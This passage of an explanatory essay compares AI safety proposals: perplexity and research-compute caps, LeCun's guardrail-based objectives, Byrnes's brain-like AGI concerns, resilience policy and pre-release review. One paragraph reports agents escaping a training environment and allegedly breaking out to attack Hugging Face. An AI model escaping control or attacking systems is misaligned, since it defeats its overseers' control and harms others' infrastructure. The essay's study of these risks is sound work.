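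Estimates of how much a perplexity cap would slow progress are uncertain. Ivanov calculates from open models that it could at most halve the speed, if the same pattern holds at the leading companies. The effect would be smaller if companies moved their effort to reinforcement learning. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that further training of existing base models could produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could probably build smarter systems despite the cap. They also expect companies to keep discovering better pretraining methods while the cap holds. Someone could steal those methods, or a company could use them all at once when the cap ended. They still support the proposal as a first standard that companies could improve.

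Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would limit research instead. Companies would disclose how they use their compute, an auditor would verify the figures, and compute would move from capabilities research to serving customers and safety work. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration in AI progress by a year.

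Each proposal fits a different view of scaling. A limit on perplexity makes most sense on the narrow reading, under which better text prediction produces general intelligence. Kaplan's measures suit the broad reading, since they also cover what later training adds. On the new-ideas view, a perplexity limit might miss the dangerous system. LeCun's JEPA models, for example, predict embeddings instead of tokens, so they have no perplexity on text. A cap on research compute would cover them, unless the missing idea needed very little compute.

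### LeCun and Byrnes: the same doubt, opposite conclusions

Yann LeCun thinks language models are too limited to be a serious threat to humanity. In 2024 he wrote that researchers needed at least a hint of a design for something smarter than a house cat before urgently working out how to control AI much smarter than people. He expects researchers to make advanced AI safe while developing it, as engineers did with aircraft.

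LeCun's own design puts safety into the objectives. The system uses its world model to predict the result of each plan, adds up the plan's penalties and chooses the plan with the lowest total. Some penalties measure how far the plan is from completing the task, while others are guardrails that the designers build in. Suppose a robot fetching coffee can take a direct route, which has a penalty of 2 for time but passes dangerously close to a child, adding 100. A longer route has a penalty of 5 for time and no guardrail penalty, so the robot takes it. A user couldn't talk the robot out of this, because the guardrail is part of the calculation. LeCun contrasts this with language models, which learn good behaviour in training but can sometimes misbehave when given a clever prompt.

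LeCun's design is safe only if its guardrails cover every important harm and its world model predicts those harms. Amodei and colleagues described a robot that knocks over a vase while moving a box across a room, because nobody had included the vase in its objective. A guardrail against hitting people wouldn't prevent this. So some safety research on present systems would still apply to LeCun's design, even if he is right that AGI will need a new architecture.

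LeCun's low estimate of the danger from language models has also become harder to defend. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from its training environment. In November, California's attorney general sued the company, alleging that it had lost control of its agents at least 80 times in testing. The state also alleges, according to The Rupture Brief, that in July hundreds of agents broke out and attacked the AI hosting platform Hugging Face for more than two days. No court has tested the state's allegations, but a system doesn't need to be AGI to do this kind of damage.

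Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, also expects AGI to come from a different design, and this makes him more worried. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), he describes a system that learns about the world much as the human brain does, with built-in drives that determine what it wants. He thinks language models behave decently largely because they imitate people, and that a system that learned mainly from its own rewards would not pick up human habits this way. He has also argued that a brain-like design might need surprisingly little compute and could go from unimpressive to superhuman quickly. If so, a compute threshold would miss it, and tests of leading language models would give no warning.

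Byrnes therefore studies how the brain produces social instincts such as compassion, hoping that researchers can build something similar into a machine. In 2023 he criticised LeCun's plan, arguing that nobody knows how to write built-in objectives that would make such a system care about people. Both think language models are not the route to AGI, and both expect AGI to have a world model and built-in motives. They disagree about how hard those motives are to specify, which no result about scaling could settle.

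Byrnes's view is difficult to test because the system he fears doesn't exist yet. Christiano's approach has the practical advantage that researchers can at least find out when an idea fails on a current model.

### Resilience and reliability

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to change society over decades, with people remaining in control. Their priority is resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They would rather strengthen defences where attacks happen than rely on models to refuse harmful requests. A model can't distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive e-mail from a fraudster's, but an e-mail provider can look for signs of fraud.

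They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, because this concentrates power and creates single points of failure. Larsen and colleagues want nearly the opposite policy, with shared limits on the leading developers.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that scaling alone will lead to AGI, but their safety priorities depend more on how fast companies and governments adopt AI. They could accept the broad reading of "scaling alone" and still favour resilience if adoption stayed slow. Resilience works well against frequent, limited harms such as fraud, because defenders can learn from each attack, but it offers less protection against a first accident too large to recover from.

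Gary Marcus worries most about systems that companies release widely before they are reliable. In a 2023 essay he distinguished the risks of AI from the risks of AGI and wrote that mediocre AI could do great harm, for example through disinformation or bad medical advice. That May he told the US Senate that an agency should review AI systems for safety before wide release, much as regulators review drugs. This proposal follows from his belief that neural networks are unreliable, but people who believe in scaling also have reason to want these reviews, because a model that wins users over by doing most jobs well can do more damage when it fails.

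### The costs of being wrong

Governments and companies have to decide what to prepare for before the dispute ends. If they prepare for AGI from scaling and it doesn't come, they will have spent money on safety methods that don't transfer and perhaps delayed useful products. If they assume that AGI needs a distant breakthrough and scaling produces it soon, they may have no time to correct the mistake. Sarma and colleagues warn that if AGI arrives within one to four years, as some credible forecasters expect, institutions would have to do much of their preparation in far less time or risk finishing too late.

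A simple rule shows why a doubtful forecast can still justify preparation:

prepare if p × r × L > C

Here p is the chance of the dangerous outcome, L is the loss it would cause, r is the share of that loss that preparation would prevent, and C is what people give up to prepare. If L is 100 times C and r is a fifth, preparing is worthwhile whenever p is above 5 percent. Many AAAI survey respondents who called scaling "unlikely" to produce AGI might still put the chance above 5 percent. The rule is less favourable to a long halt in AI research, where C includes the medical and scientific benefits that people would go without.

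In Byrnes's scenario, a new kind of AI comes suddenly from a small group. A government that had watched only the largest language models could then be just as unprepared as one that had ignored AI. But the usual argument depends on a new kind of AI coming later and leaving more time to prepare.

Sarma and colleagues compare AGI to a crisis over Taiwan, which governments plan for even if they think it unlikely. They recommend requiring different evidence for different measures. Help for displaced workers can wait until job losses appear, while safety and security measures should depend on what AI systems can do. They also want governments to decide in advance which events would make them revise their plans. Their suggestions include AI completing software projects of several weeks, which could be only months away, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

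Several of their recommendations make sense whichever side is right about scaling. Independent organisations can test finished systems of any architecture on problems that developers haven't seen. Sarma and colleagues want these tests to continue throughout the year, because annual assessments would be too slow if AI changes quickly. They also want AI companies to measure how much AI speeds up their own research, as Kaplan does. This matters on both views because faster research could lead sooner to either more powerful versions of today's systems or the missing idea.

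Better security against theft is also useful on both views, because an unreleased algorithm could be as valuable to a thief as a trained model. Incident reports help too, provided the law requires them for any AI system that does serious damage, not only those trained with more than a set amount of compute.
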